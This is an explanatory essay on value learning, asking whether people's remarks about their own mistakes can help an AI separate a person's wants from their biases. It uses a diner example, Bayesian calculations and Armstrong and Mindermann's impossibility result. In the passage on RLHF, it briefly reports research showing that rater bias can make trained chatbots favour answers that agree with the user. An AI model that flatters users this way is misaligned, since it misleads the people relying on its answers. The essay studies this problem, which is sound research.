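# People's statements about their own mistakes as evidence for identifying human biases

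## What problem are these remarks supposed to solve?

Value learning is artificial intelligence research that aims to build systems, called value learners, that infer what a person wants from evidence such as the person's choices and statements. Researchers took up the idea because goals written by hand tend to produce behaviour that nobody intended. But people sometimes choose badly, and a value learner that treats every choice as a sign of what a person wants will treat errors that way too. People sometimes say that one of their own choices was an error, with or without giving a cause. One proposal is that a value learner could use such statements, called mistake remarks, to find out which choices to disregard.

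A diner eats at the same restaurant most evenings. She orders the salad when she is rested and the burger when she is tired. The morning after a burger, she says, "I chose badly because I was tired."

Her orders have two possible explanations. She may want salad every evening but order the wrong thing when she is tired. Or what she wants may change with how tired she is, in which case she gets the dinner she wants every time. A system that planned her meals would have to pick one explanation. If tiredness makes her err, the system should steer her towards salad on tired evenings, but if tiredness changes what she wants, this would keep her from having a burger when she wants one.

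*Effects of sleep deprivation on food-related Pavlovian-instrumental transfer* cites a meta-analysis in which experimental sleep deprivation raised people's intake by an average of 385 calories a day. This increase doesn't show that they ate the extra food in error, because sleep loss may have changed what they wanted. In *The effects of sleep restriction and time of day on food-specific impulsivity*, researchers set out to measure how well people hold back from high-calorie food, which bears on whether they eat it in error, and how much they like it, which bears on whether their wishes have changed. The researchers expected short sleep to weaken restraint and increase liking, so even a clear laboratory result might not rule out either explanation.

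### Reward, planner and policy

A reward function, written R, describes in numbers what a person wants. For the diner, it could give salad a 1 and the burger a 0. The numbers may also depend on her condition, so that the burger gets the 1 and salad the 0 on evenings when she is tired.

Her policy, written π, is the full rule for what she does and says in every situation. It includes ordering salad when rested and a burger when tired, as well as her remark the next morning. A value learner normally has only samples of the policy, such as a few weeks of orders.

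The planner, p, is the process, biases included, that turns a person's reward function, R, into her policy, π. It covers habit, impulse and forgetting as well as deliberation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this relation as p(R) = π. A planner–reward pair (p, R) is then one way of splitting a policy into what the person wants and how well she pursues it.

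On the error account, the diner's R is constant and favours salad, but her planner fails when she is tired, so each burger she chooses is worth less by her own standard than the salad. The shortfall is the difference in value between the best available choice and the one she makes. (Machine learning calls this "regret", but it doesn't mean the feeling.) On the changing-wish account, R varies, the planner works perfectly and the shortfall is zero every night.

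### Noise averages out and bias does not

Many value learners assume that people usually pick the better option and slip at random. In the standard version of this assumption, which researchers call Boltzmann or noisy rationality, the chance that the diner orders salad is

P(salad) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(salad) − R(burger)])).

β measures how reliably she follows her own wants. At β = 0, she picks each dish half the time. If salad is worth one unit more to her than the burger and β is 2, she orders salad about 88 per cent of the time. At any positive β, she orders the dish she prefers more often than the other. Random slips therefore do little lasting harm, because they stay in the minority and each further evening of data reduces their influence.

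That same property makes a bias dangerous. A bias is a systematic, non-random way in which choices fall short of what the person wants. Suppose the diner always wants salad, but a hard year leaves her tired on most evenings. She now orders more burgers than salads, and the formula can fit her orders only by giving the burger the higher number. Data from more evenings will make the learner more confident in this wrong answer. Recording how tired she was doesn't help, because the learner will then fit the two kinds of evening separately and conclude that she wants burgers when tired. This is the second account, and the learner will reach it whichever account is true.

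Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what the person values. They therefore widened the set of planners that the learner considers to include hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, with k setting the strength of the effect. Someone who discounts like this takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. In one test, an agent in a small grid world ended up at a donut shop on two trips out of three and at a vegetarian café on the third. A learner without the discounting inferred a preference for donuts. The learner with it gave a modest probability of 0.59, based on only those three trips,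 that the agent preferred the café, even though the agent had gone there less often.

In a longer example from Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. After six days of waiting, a learner that allows only for random noise is very confident that the task is worth less to her than the effort it takes. When she finishes on the ninth day, its estimate jumps back roughly to where it started because it now attributes the whole sequence to heavy noise, so it has learned almost nothing from the nine days. A learner that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care.

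Both successes depended on someone having listed the right bias beforehand. Adjusting β is not a general substitute for listing the right bias. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that in simulations of short-sighted and otherwise biased people, tuning β often helped but could not always capture their behaviour.

The same problem arises today in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training chatbots in which paid raters compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that the usual fixed β treats the raters' errors as uniform noise, when real errors are systematic and depend on context. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe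 a case much like the tired diner. They suggest that the effect of strain on raters fades as labels accumulate if the strain varies independently and pushes judgements in no particular direction, but enters the learned reward if the strain is persistent and pushes judgements one way. They offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, rather than as a measured effect. The general mechanism has firmer support. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions under which a bias in raters' preferences makes the learned reward favour answers that agree with the user, a tendency that training then amplifies.

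### Why more behaviour does not settle it

If listing the biases by hand is hopeless, a learner might infer both the biases and what people want from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explores this approach and notes the obstacle that either a term in the reward function or a bias in planning could explain any particular behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the planner–reward pair cannot be determined from a person's behaviour, even if the learner knows the person's complete policy and has nothing left to observe. Any reward function is compatible with that policy, given a suitable planner. Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, because some absurd pairs are about as simple as the sensible one, or simpler.

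In the diner's case at least four pairs produce the same orders.

| What she wants (R) | How wants become orders (p) | The burger on a tired evening |
|---|---|---|
| Salad every evening | Chooses well when rested, slips when tired | An error |
| Salad when rested, burger when tired | Always chooses well | What she wanted |
| Burger every evening | Defers to other people's expectations when rested, stops bothering when tired | What she wanted; the salads were the errors |
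| Burger when rested, salad when tired | Always picks the worse dish | An error, like all her orders |

The idea that the diner has wanted burgers all along has a parallel in a toy agent described in Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*. The agent presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses a different one. The switch, like the diner's tiredness, might override what the agent wants, free it from a constraint, or change what it likes. Anyone can read the agent's entire program and still not know which of these the switch does.

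Nobody would believe that a diner always picks the worse dish, but no order she places counts against it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions this sort of perverse agent as a hypothesis that observation cannot separate from the plausible ones. People reject it because they add an assumption of their own to the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning one that observation cannot supply and that favours one planner–reward pair over another with the same policy. For example, the assumption that people are at least roughly rational rules out the diner who always picks the worse dish.

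It helps much less in deciding between an error and a changed wish. That depends on whether tiredness is a legitimate reason for someone's wants to change. *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, a post by Armstrong, observes that nobody thinks a person irrational for wanting cereal in the morning and curry at lunch. But almost everyone sees an error when a shopper offers more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number, an effect psychologists call anchoring. As a reason for changing a preference, tiredness seems to fall somewhere between the time of day and a random number, and people could reasonably disagree about where.

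A system that predicts the diner's orders correctly still needs a model of the diner's mistakes if it is to choose better than the diner does. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, writes that the error model "isn't an afterthought", because a perfect predictor of human behaviour can only imitate people. To do better, a system needs to know which parts of a person's policy to discard, and only a model of the person's mistakes can provide that information.

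### An anchor, or more behaviour

People's remarks about their own mistakes seem to offer an easy way to get the missing assumption. The designer assumes that such remarks are true and uses each one as an error label for the choice it concerns. Once Tuesday's burger is labeled an error, the learner can rule out both a change in what the diner wanted and a lifelong taste for burgers. The stated cause, tiredness, also lets the learner rule out a diner who always picks the worse dish, since that diner would have erred on Tuesday for a different reason.

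The first of the two views tested in the rest of the discussion is that remarks like this can anchor a model of human bias. Armstrong proposed a version of it in *Normative assumptions: regret*, assuming that feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about a person's reward function. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a handful of labelled examples would be enough for a learner to form a workable category of bias. The learner could then use that category to interpret psychology papers, fiction and the rest of what people have written about one another. A few remarks about burgers would then also help it recognize bias in late-night purchases and angry emails.

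The opposing view is that a person's policy includes what they say, so a planner–reward pair has to explain the diner's remark as well as her eating the burger. If she orders salad for the sake of appearances, she may well apologise for the burger for the same reason. In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, one of the simplest explanations of everything people do and say is that they are always rational and that their statements are "speech acts", made for effect like a dishonest politician's speech. Sincerity would not remove the difficulty. *Human irrationality* (2021) notes that researchers have no independent access to a real person's reward function, and that irrationality may affect people's explicit reports of it as well as their behaviour. Asking other people to mark which remarks are reliable raises the same problem, since their judgements are human statements too.

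Both views are compatible with the impossibility result, but they differ on how much one assumption about remarks helps. Armstrong asks whether the assumption about regret is correct and answers "kinda?" Someone who complains in private about a present is probably sincere, but may not be when thanking a beloved but formal relative for it. So the assumption has to come with a description of when it applies, which the learner cannot get from behaviour alone.

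## How would a remark about a mistake change what a system infers?

### From regret to labelled biases

A puzzle led Armstrong to consider regret. If behaviour alone cannot separate wants from biases, people should be unable to separate them either, yet they judge each other's wants and errors all the time and often agree. When Evans and colleagues showed volunteers the same choices they had shown their model, the volunteers, like the model, explained them as systematic departures from the best course of action. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, and Armstrong tried to identify them in a series of 2017 posts.

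Regret was an early candidate because people use it to work out what they want. Someone who regrets a purchase usually concludes that they didn't want the thing, so *Normative assumptions: regret* proposes that a learner trust regret. A follow-up post in November 2017, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, separates regret about an outcome from regret about one's own action. A diner who is sorry that the kitchen burned her burger reveals something about R. If she asks herself "Why didn't I stop to think?", she is criticizing her planner, and Armstrong thinks this kind of regret helps people see themselves as partly irrational. A remark about a mistake normally expresses regret about one's own action.

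In the November post, Armstrong also considers training a system on everything people say about their values and about how reliable those statements are. He expects this to work passably as a definition of human values but to fail badly in unusual cases. He would rather have designers first teach the system to recognise the main human emotions and the stories people tell about themselves, before letting it read people's answers and ask its own questions. He admits that this still relies on human labels. He suspects it would be more stable than letting the system invent its own categories, but he offers no test.

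In March 2018 he added an assumption about sincerity in *Using lying to detect human values*, which suggests training a system to detect lies about facts and then applying it to statements about values, assuming that both kinds of lie look alike. A reader objected that people who claim values they plainly lack mostly believe what they are saying. A lie detector would not flag a diner who sincerely misjudged her own dinner.

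Later that year, *Future directions for ambitious value learning* listed the regret assumption among the ways around the impossibility result. It also suggested assuming that inferences from speech and from action should mostly agree, with rules for cases where they conflict. Its author knew of no work that resolved such conflicts. Every remark about a mistake creates one, as when the diner ordered the burger and then called that a mistake, so what a system infers from these remarks would depend mostly on the rules for conflicts.

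The 2020 post on optimistic and pessimistic scenarios moves from regret to the idea that a handful of labels might make everything else people have written usable. Armstrong's examples include "people are at least weakly rational" and a note that anchoring, as shown in a given scenario, is a bias. Nothing in the post requires the labels to come from the person who made the choice. Treating remarks about mistakes as error labels combines this idea with the earlier one about regret, so the diner supplies some of the labels herself.

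Whether a few labels are enough depends on how much biases have in common. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, while hindsight bias, racial bias and the illusion of control resemble neither anchoring nor one another. A learner that has seen labels only for choosing burgers when tired might form a category that covers midnight snacks but fails on hindsight bias. More labels would extend the category slightly. In the pessimistic scenario, a more sophisticated algorithm would do no better, because there are no clear boundaries between preferences, beliefs and biases.

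Sammy Martin, replying to that post, proposed a way to reduce the number of labels needed. People's preferences should show both in what they do and in what they approve of, but many biases affect the two differently. For instance, people discount the future more steeply in their actions than in their stated preferences. A learner could compare the two and treat the differences as bias, as when the diner eats a burger but disapproves of doing so. But approval may be biased too. If she approves of salad only for show, the learner will mistake her choice of the burger for a bias. Martin still expected to need some labels and regarded how far the method would reduce their number as an empirical question.

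The 2021 post *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that even less instruction might be enough. A system that already understands human concepts might only need to be told to take a collection of psychology research as roughly true. A commenter concedes that this would not produce exactly the right assumptions, but expects it to come closer than other approaches.

### What a remark can supply

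A remark about a mistake can show a system that a choice was an error, which option would have been better, and what caused the error. Many remarks give only some of this information. "I shouldn't have eaten that" only identifies an error, while "I should have had the soup" also names a better dish.

When the menu has only salad and burgers, a diner who calls her burger a mistake implies that the salad was better. If the menu also has soup, the same remark implies only that salad or soup was better. Three dishes can be ranked in six ways, leaving ties aside, and the remark rules out only the two rankings with the burger first. Salad is first in two of the remaining four, and soup is first in the others. If the diner says that the soup would have been better than the burger, three rankings remain, and salad is still first in one of them.

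*Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) studies "complementary labels", each of which gives a class that an item does not belong to. These are easier to collect than ordinary labels and carry less information, but a classifier can learn from them alone with a suitable loss function. So a bare error label has some use. The diner, however, comments only on dishes she has ordered. If she never orders the soup, no number of complaints about burgers will show whether she prefers soup to salad.

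A learner also needs a rule for turning a sentence into a claim about rewards. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat everything a person does or says as a choice from a set of options, and apply the noisy-rationality formula to that choice. A sentence has no reward of its own, so a "grounding function" maps it to the outcomes that fit it. In their treatment of language, the learner gives each fitting outcome equal weight and averages the rewards:

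P(sentence c) = exp(β · average R of outcomes fitting c) / (sum of the same term over every sentence available).

Suppose salad is worth 1 to the diner, the burger 0.4 and the soup −1. A simple grounding would map "the burger was a mistake" to any dinner except a burger. Those dinners average 0, which is less than the burger's 0.4, so the formula makes the remark unlikely even though the salad was better. A learner that heard the remark would then raise its estimate of the soup's value. If the remark instead maps to the best of the other dishes, the formula compares the burger with the salad and makes the remark likely. Choosing between these groundings requires an assumption about what she meant, which can't be tested by observing what she eats.

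The stated cause mainly affects what the learner infers about her other choices. Without it, her remark labels only Tuesday's burger a mistake. "Because I was tired" extends the label to every burger she ate when tired, including those she never mentioned, while "because everyone else was having one" would extend it to burgers she ate when everyone else was having one. The learner can partly check the stated cause by looking at whether her orders show that she eats burgers mainly when tired, but this cannot show that the burgers were mistakes.

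Naming the cause of a mistake also doesn't tell us how large its effect is. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that knowing anchoring exists is not enough to model it. A full account would also have to give its strength and explain details such as why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Similarly, if she says she was tired, we still don't know how tired she has to be before her choices go wrong, or how far wrong they go.

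A remark can correctly identify a bias and still leave a person's preferences unclear. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) describes a person bidding for chocolate after hearing an irrelevant number. The bids follow the number, and they are higher for milk chocolate, described as "sweet", than for dark, described as "sour". Six combinations of preferences and biases produce these bids. The bidder may be anchored by the number or may enjoy naming a price close to it. Separately, the bidder may prefer milk chocolate, or may prefer dark but bid less for it because the word "sour" distorts the bid or spoils the taste. Suppose the bidder then says, "That number threw me." A learner that believes this can discard the three combinations in which the bidder enjoys matching the number, but the other three still differ on which chocolate the bidder prefers.

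The stated cause may also be slightly wrong. Perhaps the diner orders burgers on days when she has skipped lunch, which are usually the days when she is tired. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, in the worst case, a model of a person can be close to the truth and still lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward, if the learner picks whichever reward makes the data most likely. The same paper shows that, under mild assumptions about behaviour, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. In its tests with simulated biases and with real human demonstrations, small mistakes in the model did not produce large mistakes in the reward. A nearly correct cause will therefore often do limited harm, but a designer who relies on this is assuming that those conditions on behaviour hold.

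### How far one remark moves the odds

A learner can use Bayes' rule to work out how a remark affects the diner's case. The rule multiplies the odds of one explanation over another by how many times more probable the evidence is under the first than under the second. Suppose the learner considers only the error account and the changing-wish account, and starts with even odds.

We can imagine 100 versions of the diner for each account, who all order the same dinners but differ in what they say afterwards. On the error account, 30 of the 100 say the next morning that they chose badly because they were tired, compared with 5 on the changing-wish account. When the learner hears this remark, it discards every version that didn't make it, which leaves 30 from the error account and 5 from the other. The probability of the error account is therefore 30/35, or 86 per cent.

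The 5 carries most of the argument. Changing it gives these results:

| Chance of the remark if she errs when tired | Chance of the remark if she wants the burger when tired | Probability of the error account after the remark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 86% |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 55% |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 43% |

In the first row, she seldom apologises for a dinner she wanted. In the second, she does so almost as readily as for a real error, so the remark is only weak evidence. In the last, she apologises more readily for dinners she wanted, perhaps because someone at home disapproves of burgers, so the remark is evidence against the error account. Only the ratio of the two chances affects the result, so chances of 0.90 and 0.15 would also give 86 per cent. A morning without the remark is evidence too, and with the first row's figures it lowers the probability of the error account from 50 to 42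 per cent.

The result also depends on the starting odds. With the first row's figures, a learner that began by giving the error account a 10 per cent chance would reach only 40 per cent after the remark. Comparing only two accounts also makes the remark look like stronger evidence of error than it is. A third account could be that the diner always wants burgers and orders salad for the sake of appearances. If such a diner has a 0.40 chance of making the remark and all three accounts start at one third, the remark lowers the changing-wish account to 7 per cent but raises the error account only to 40 per cent, because the appearances account rises to 53 per cent.

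Each version of the diner is a planner–reward pair that fixes everything she does and says, so nothing she has done or said favours one surviving version over another. The 30 and the 5 came from the learner's starting weights, which contain a normative assumption. *Normative assumptions: regret* describes two equivalent ways to add such an assumption. The designer can change the prior, giving little weight to pairs in which people disown dinners they wanted. Or the designer can leave the accounts evenly matched, say with 30 surviving versions each, and add an extra update that multiplies the odds by six whenever the learner hears such a remark. Both give 86 per cent. The prior can be harder to compute because it has to cover every possible pair in advance, while the extra update is needed only once the learner hears the remark, but in other problems the prior is easier.

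A survey could measure how often people apologise after eating burgers, but it could not supply the 0.05, which is the rate among people who had wanted their burgers. Researchers would first have to know who those people were, which is what they were trying to infer from the remark. Armstrong concludes that normative assumptions are part of the definition of a person's reward function, not a means of converging on a reward that already exists. One reader replied that this assumes moral anti-realism, the view that there are no independent facts about value to discover, but someone has to choose the number whether or not such facts exist.

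Their choice amounts to a theory of why people speak. Jeon and colleagues assume in their formula that people choose their words, at least approximately, to get the outcomes they want. This assumption fits someone instructing a robot better than it fits the diner if she is chatting to her sister, since nothing she says then will change Tuesday's dinner. Their method also requires a list of what she could have said instead. Switching off a robot is informative because the person could have left it running, and an apology is informative to the extent that the speaker could comfortably have said nothing. The learner can't observe this list, so it has to guess, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse.

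### Why three remarks are not three pieces of evidence

Suppose the diner makes the same remark after three burgers. With chances of 0.30 and 0.05, each remark multiplies the odds by six, so a learner that treats the remarks as independent multiplies them by 216 and becomes 99.5 per cent sure of the error account. But she may always make excuses. A reader of the regret post imagined a person who regrets every choice, so that person's regret carries no information about preferences.

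The model can include the possibility that the diner is a habitual excuse-maker, who blames tiredness after every burger, without changing the probability of a single remark. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of this on either account. If she is not an excuse-maker, she never apologises for a burger she wanted, and she apologises for a real error about 26 per cent of the time. The probability of one remark is then still 0.30 on the error account and 0.05 on the changing-wish account.

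After three remarks, the probability of the error account falls to 57 per cent, because the remarks are nearly as likely on the changing-wish account. On that account, only a habitual excuse-maker could have made them, and such a person would make all three, so their combined probability is 0.05 rather than 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05. On the error account, it is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.26³, or about 0.067.

| Remarks, one after each burger | Treated as independent | Habit tracked separately | Everything in one model |
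|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| 2 | 97% | 91% | 70% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 92% | 57% |

The middle column shows a subtler error, which Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) analyse for models of testimony in *Formal models of source reliability*. The learner revises its view of the diner's habits after each remark but stores it separately from its view of her wants, so it loses the connection between them. After the first remark, if she wanted the burger, she must be an excuse-maker, and is therefore certain to make the next remark. Merdes and colleagues argue that the correct method puts all the reports from one source into a single model, since the first report changes the probability of the next. They add that an agent receiving reports over time would have to remember every one and redo the calculation, which they consider unrealistic. In the diner's case, a learner can avoid this by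 keeping the joint probabilities, but there would be too many to keep for a person's remarks about a whole life.

Repeating a remark can sometimes make it stronger evidence. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) discusses a result about measuring instruments. When nobody knows how reliable an instrument is, repeated agreement makes it less likely that the readings are just noise, and a second reading from the same instrument can sometimes be more informative than one from another. A diner who apologised at random would probably not do so three mornings in a row. But repetition doesn't distinguish an honest report from a habit, because both produce perfect agreement. Asking someone else may not help either. In an example from the paper, two friends predict a thunderstorm, and the second prediction adds less if both heard the same radio forecast. If the diner's husband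 also blames her tiredness, the learner needs to know whether he noticed it himself or heard it from her.

If the diner blamed tiredness after every burger, the one-model column would fall back towards 50 per cent, where the learner started. A single burger with no remark would reverse this, because it would show that she is not a habitual excuse-maker. In this toy model, the silence would make the error account certain, but only because of the assumption that only habitual excuse-makers apologise for burgers they wanted. Under a less extreme assumption, it would still be strong evidence. A dataset that kept only her remarks, as error labels, would not record the silence.

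## Do the remarks escape the impossibility result?

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

The proof that behaviour cannot separate wants from biases takes one line. Armstrong and Mindermann count any function from reward functions to policies as a planner. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is some planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, they pick the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The second half of the theorem is that if a planner can produce π at all, some reward function makes it do so, which is true by definition.

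The diner's orders therefore fit a taste for salad, a taste for burgers or a wish to eat nothing, as long as the learner will consider a planner that orders the same dinners regardless. To avoid such planners, the learner has to give them low weight. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = sum over all planners p of P(π | R, p) · P(p),

and this has no value until someone supplies P(p), the prior probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann see here an instance of Hume's point that nobody can conclude what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

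The possible harm is large. An earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals carries over to this problem. For any policy a system follows, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the largest that any policy could have under any reward function. If that largest shortfall is 10 units, then every plan the system could make for the diner falls short by at least 5 under some reward function that her behaviour does not exclude.

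Economists have known a milder version of the problem since the 1990s. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that we can learn only the difference in value between two actions from the odds that someone picks one over the other. A diner who orders salad 88 per cent of the time and a burger otherwise values the salad about 2 units more, since log(0.88/0.12) is about 2, but the dishes could be worth 2 and 0 or 12 and 10. This doesn't matter for a single dinner, because the ranking stays the same. But when choices have later consequences, several combinations of rewards, beliefs and patience can fit the same policy, even if the learner assumes that people pursue their wants well.

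The theorem allows absurd planners, but a much narrower set of candidates can leave a similar gap. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a person who repeatedly picks among options that pay off at unknown rates. Each time, the person draws a random guess about every option from their current beliefs and picks the option with the highest guess. One type of bias in the model makes the person misperceive results at fixed rates. Suppose a diner perceives 90 per cent of good meals as good, but also 30 per cent of bad ones. At a restaurant where 80 per cent of the meals are good, she perceives 78 per cent as good, so she behaves exactly like an unbiased diner at a restaurant where 78 per cent are good. An observer who sees only her choices cannot tell which of the two she is.

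The same paper offers a way to identify confirmation bias, in which people discount bad results more heavily the surer they are. The observer forces a run of failures on the option the person favours. An unbiased person gives up on it, while a biased one who started out confident enough keeps choosing it. The test works because the observer has only two models to tell apart and knows the form of each. It doesn't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because π there already includes what the person would do after any run of failures. Biechy and colleagues also withhold the user's own feedback from the observer, since a system that received it might start echoing the user's bias. They therefore leave open whether remarks would work any better.

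### Three absurd pairs and a reversal

Armstrong and Mindermann build three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy. The first combines a reward function that is zero everywhere with the indifferent planner p_π from the proof, so the diner wants nothing and orders by rote. The second combines a reward function R_π, which gives 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to anything else, with a greedy planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Every order is then exactly what she wanted. The third changes the sign of both parts, so whatever she does is worth −1, everything else is worth 0, and an anti-greedy planner always takes the action worth least.

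The same change of sign works on any pair, including the correct one. Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. The pair (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R) because the two minus signs cancel. If the diner really wants salad and slips when she is tired, then under the reversed account she wants burgers and slips when she is rested.

Opposite preferences can both plausibly explain the same action. In an appendix to the paper, Alice has a full house at poker. Only one unlikely hand would beat it, but Bob has been playing as if he held that hand. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and believe, based on the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, even though their reward functions are exact negatives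 of each other in this situation.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists also face infinitely many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether the same preference would work here. They measure the complexity of a planner–reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Their argument starts from the simplest pair that fits the diner's policy, whatever that pair is. Applying its planner to its reward function gives π, so a program for the pair needs only a few more instructions to compute π, and a few more after that to produce any of the degenerate pairs. To compute R_π, for example, a program runs π on the situation and returns 1 if the action matches π's output. The shortest program for each degenerate pair is therefore longer than the one for the simplest pair by at most some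 constant. The constant depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that gives the correct pair a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which it takes little code to apply a planner, flip a sign or find a maximum.

This doesn't yet show that simplicity picks the wrong pair. If a learner halves the weight of a hypothesis for every extra bit of program, even a small constant matters, and the learner could still strongly favour the sensible pair over the degenerate ones if the sensible pair were the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair is much longer, because it has to specify how far the person falls short in every situation. In the degenerate pairs the shortfall is trivial, since it is always zero in two of them and the same at every step in the third. They also point out that people have failed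 for thousands of years to find a simple account of human rationality. The claim that the sensible pair is much longer is the weakest step, because they present it as a conjecture and call their arguments for it mostly qualitative.

The reversal doesn't depend on that step. A program that looks for the lowest number needs no more code than one that looks for the highest, so a sensible pair and its reversal have nearly the same length, however long the sensible pair is. Simplicity alone gives a learner no reason to think that the diner wants salad rather than the opposite.

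Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Adding running time to the measure seems to penalise R_π, since the greedy planner has to run π again for every possible action, but a slightly longer planner can avoid this by detecting that the reward function is a wrapper around π and running π once. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, fails because each degenerate pair has one part that is trivially simple. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex, as some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann, excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it doesn't exclude a combination of two of them that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

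*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that simplicity is not enough and instead learns how rewards turn into behaviour from cases where the rewards are known. That is possible in a laboratory task where an experimenter sets the payoffs, but nobody has a record of the diner's own wants to learn from.

### Remarks as more behaviour

The diner's remarks are part of her policy, so the proof covers them too. The indifferent planner produces "I chose badly because I was tired" along with her orders, and R_π assigns the sentence a reward of 1. Armstrong points out that the result still applies even when the learner also has everything people have written and the policies of all humans.

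Remarks about one's own mistakes describe the very split that the learner is looking for, but they help only if the learner takes them to mean what they appear to mean. For example, "If I were more rational, I'd be out running now" appears to describe a want and a failure to act on it. Armstrong gives the example of a saying attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. Before treating this ranking as a record of what Herodotus wanted, a sensible reader asks whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through and how war has changed since. The reader can do this only by already knowing what preferences, beliefs and biases are. A learner without that knowledge would see only that a man had produced some words.

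### What a true remark removes

Suppose the designer assumes that "the burger was a mistake" is true. Some other dish was then worth more to the diner, so the shortfall at that choice is above zero. Armstrong and Mindermann don't work out what this would do to their degenerate pairs. For one-step choices, where the value of a dinner doesn't depend on anything that follows, it takes only a little algebra. In situation s the diner takes the action π(s), and the shortfall is

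D(s) = (highest R(s, a) over all available actions a) − R(s, π(s)).

An error label on s means that D(s) > 0. If the reward function is zero everywhere, every action has the same value, so D(s) = 0. If it is R_π, the diner's action has the highest value, so again D(s) = 0. One error label therefore removes both pairs, along with every other pair in which she always chooses perfectly. The anti-greedy pair remains, because under it D(s) = 1 at every choice and she would be right to call any of them a mistake. To remove that pair, the designer needs to assume that one choice is sound, meaning that D(s) = 0 there.

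The reversed account gives the diner −R in place of R, which makes the worst dish the best. Her shortfall becomes

D′(s) = R(s, π(s)) − (lowest R(s, a) over all available actions a).

If the menu has two dishes, an error means she chose the worse one. Her dish then has the lowest value, so D′(s) = 0. This contradicts the label and rules out the reversal. In the poker example, Alice can only call or fold. If Bob turns out to have the winning hand and Alice truthfully says that calling was a mistake, it follows that she wanted the money.

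With three dishes, the label may not be enough to rule out the reversed values. If salad is worth 1, the burger 0.4 and the soup −1, the burger falls 0.6 short of the salad. Under the reversed values the soup is best and the burger falls 1.4 short of it, so the remark that the burger was a mistake is true either way. A learner could reject the reversal if the diner had named the salad as the better dish, since the reversed values put salad last. One sound choice would also be enough, because the best option under R is the worst under −R, unless the diner was indifferent between all the options.

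The designer also needs grounds for identifying the sound choice. These might be another statement, such as "I'm glad I had the salad", or an assumption that the diner chooses well when she is rested. The lack of a complaint isn't enough, since people don't mention all their errors.

### What survives every label

Suppose the diner orders four dinners from a menu of salad and burgers. She calls Tuesday's burger a mistake, and the designer assumes Wednesday's salad was a sound choice.

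| Account | Mon: rested, salad | Tue: tired, burger | Wed: rested, salad | Thu: tired, burger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants salad, slips when tired | Sound | Error | Sound | Error | Fits |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Sound | Sound | Sound | Sound | Fails on Tuesday |
| Greedy planner, R_π | Sound | Sound | Sound | Sound | Fails on Tuesday |
| Anti-greedy planner, −R_π | Error | Error | Error | Error | Fails on Wednesday |
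| Wants burgers, slips when rested | Error | Sound | Error | Sound | Fails on both |
| Spliced pair | Sound | Error | Sound | Sound | Fits |

The spliced pair in the last row adapts Armstrong and Mindermann's trick of joining two degenerate pairs. Its planner is anti-greedy on the choices labelled as errors and greedy on all the others. Its reward function gives −1 to what the diner did at each labelled choice, 1 to what she did at every other choice, and 0 to every alternative. The planner therefore reproduces all her orders. The shortfall is 1 at each labelled choice and 0 elsewhere, so the pair fits every label, and it would still do so however many labels the designer added.

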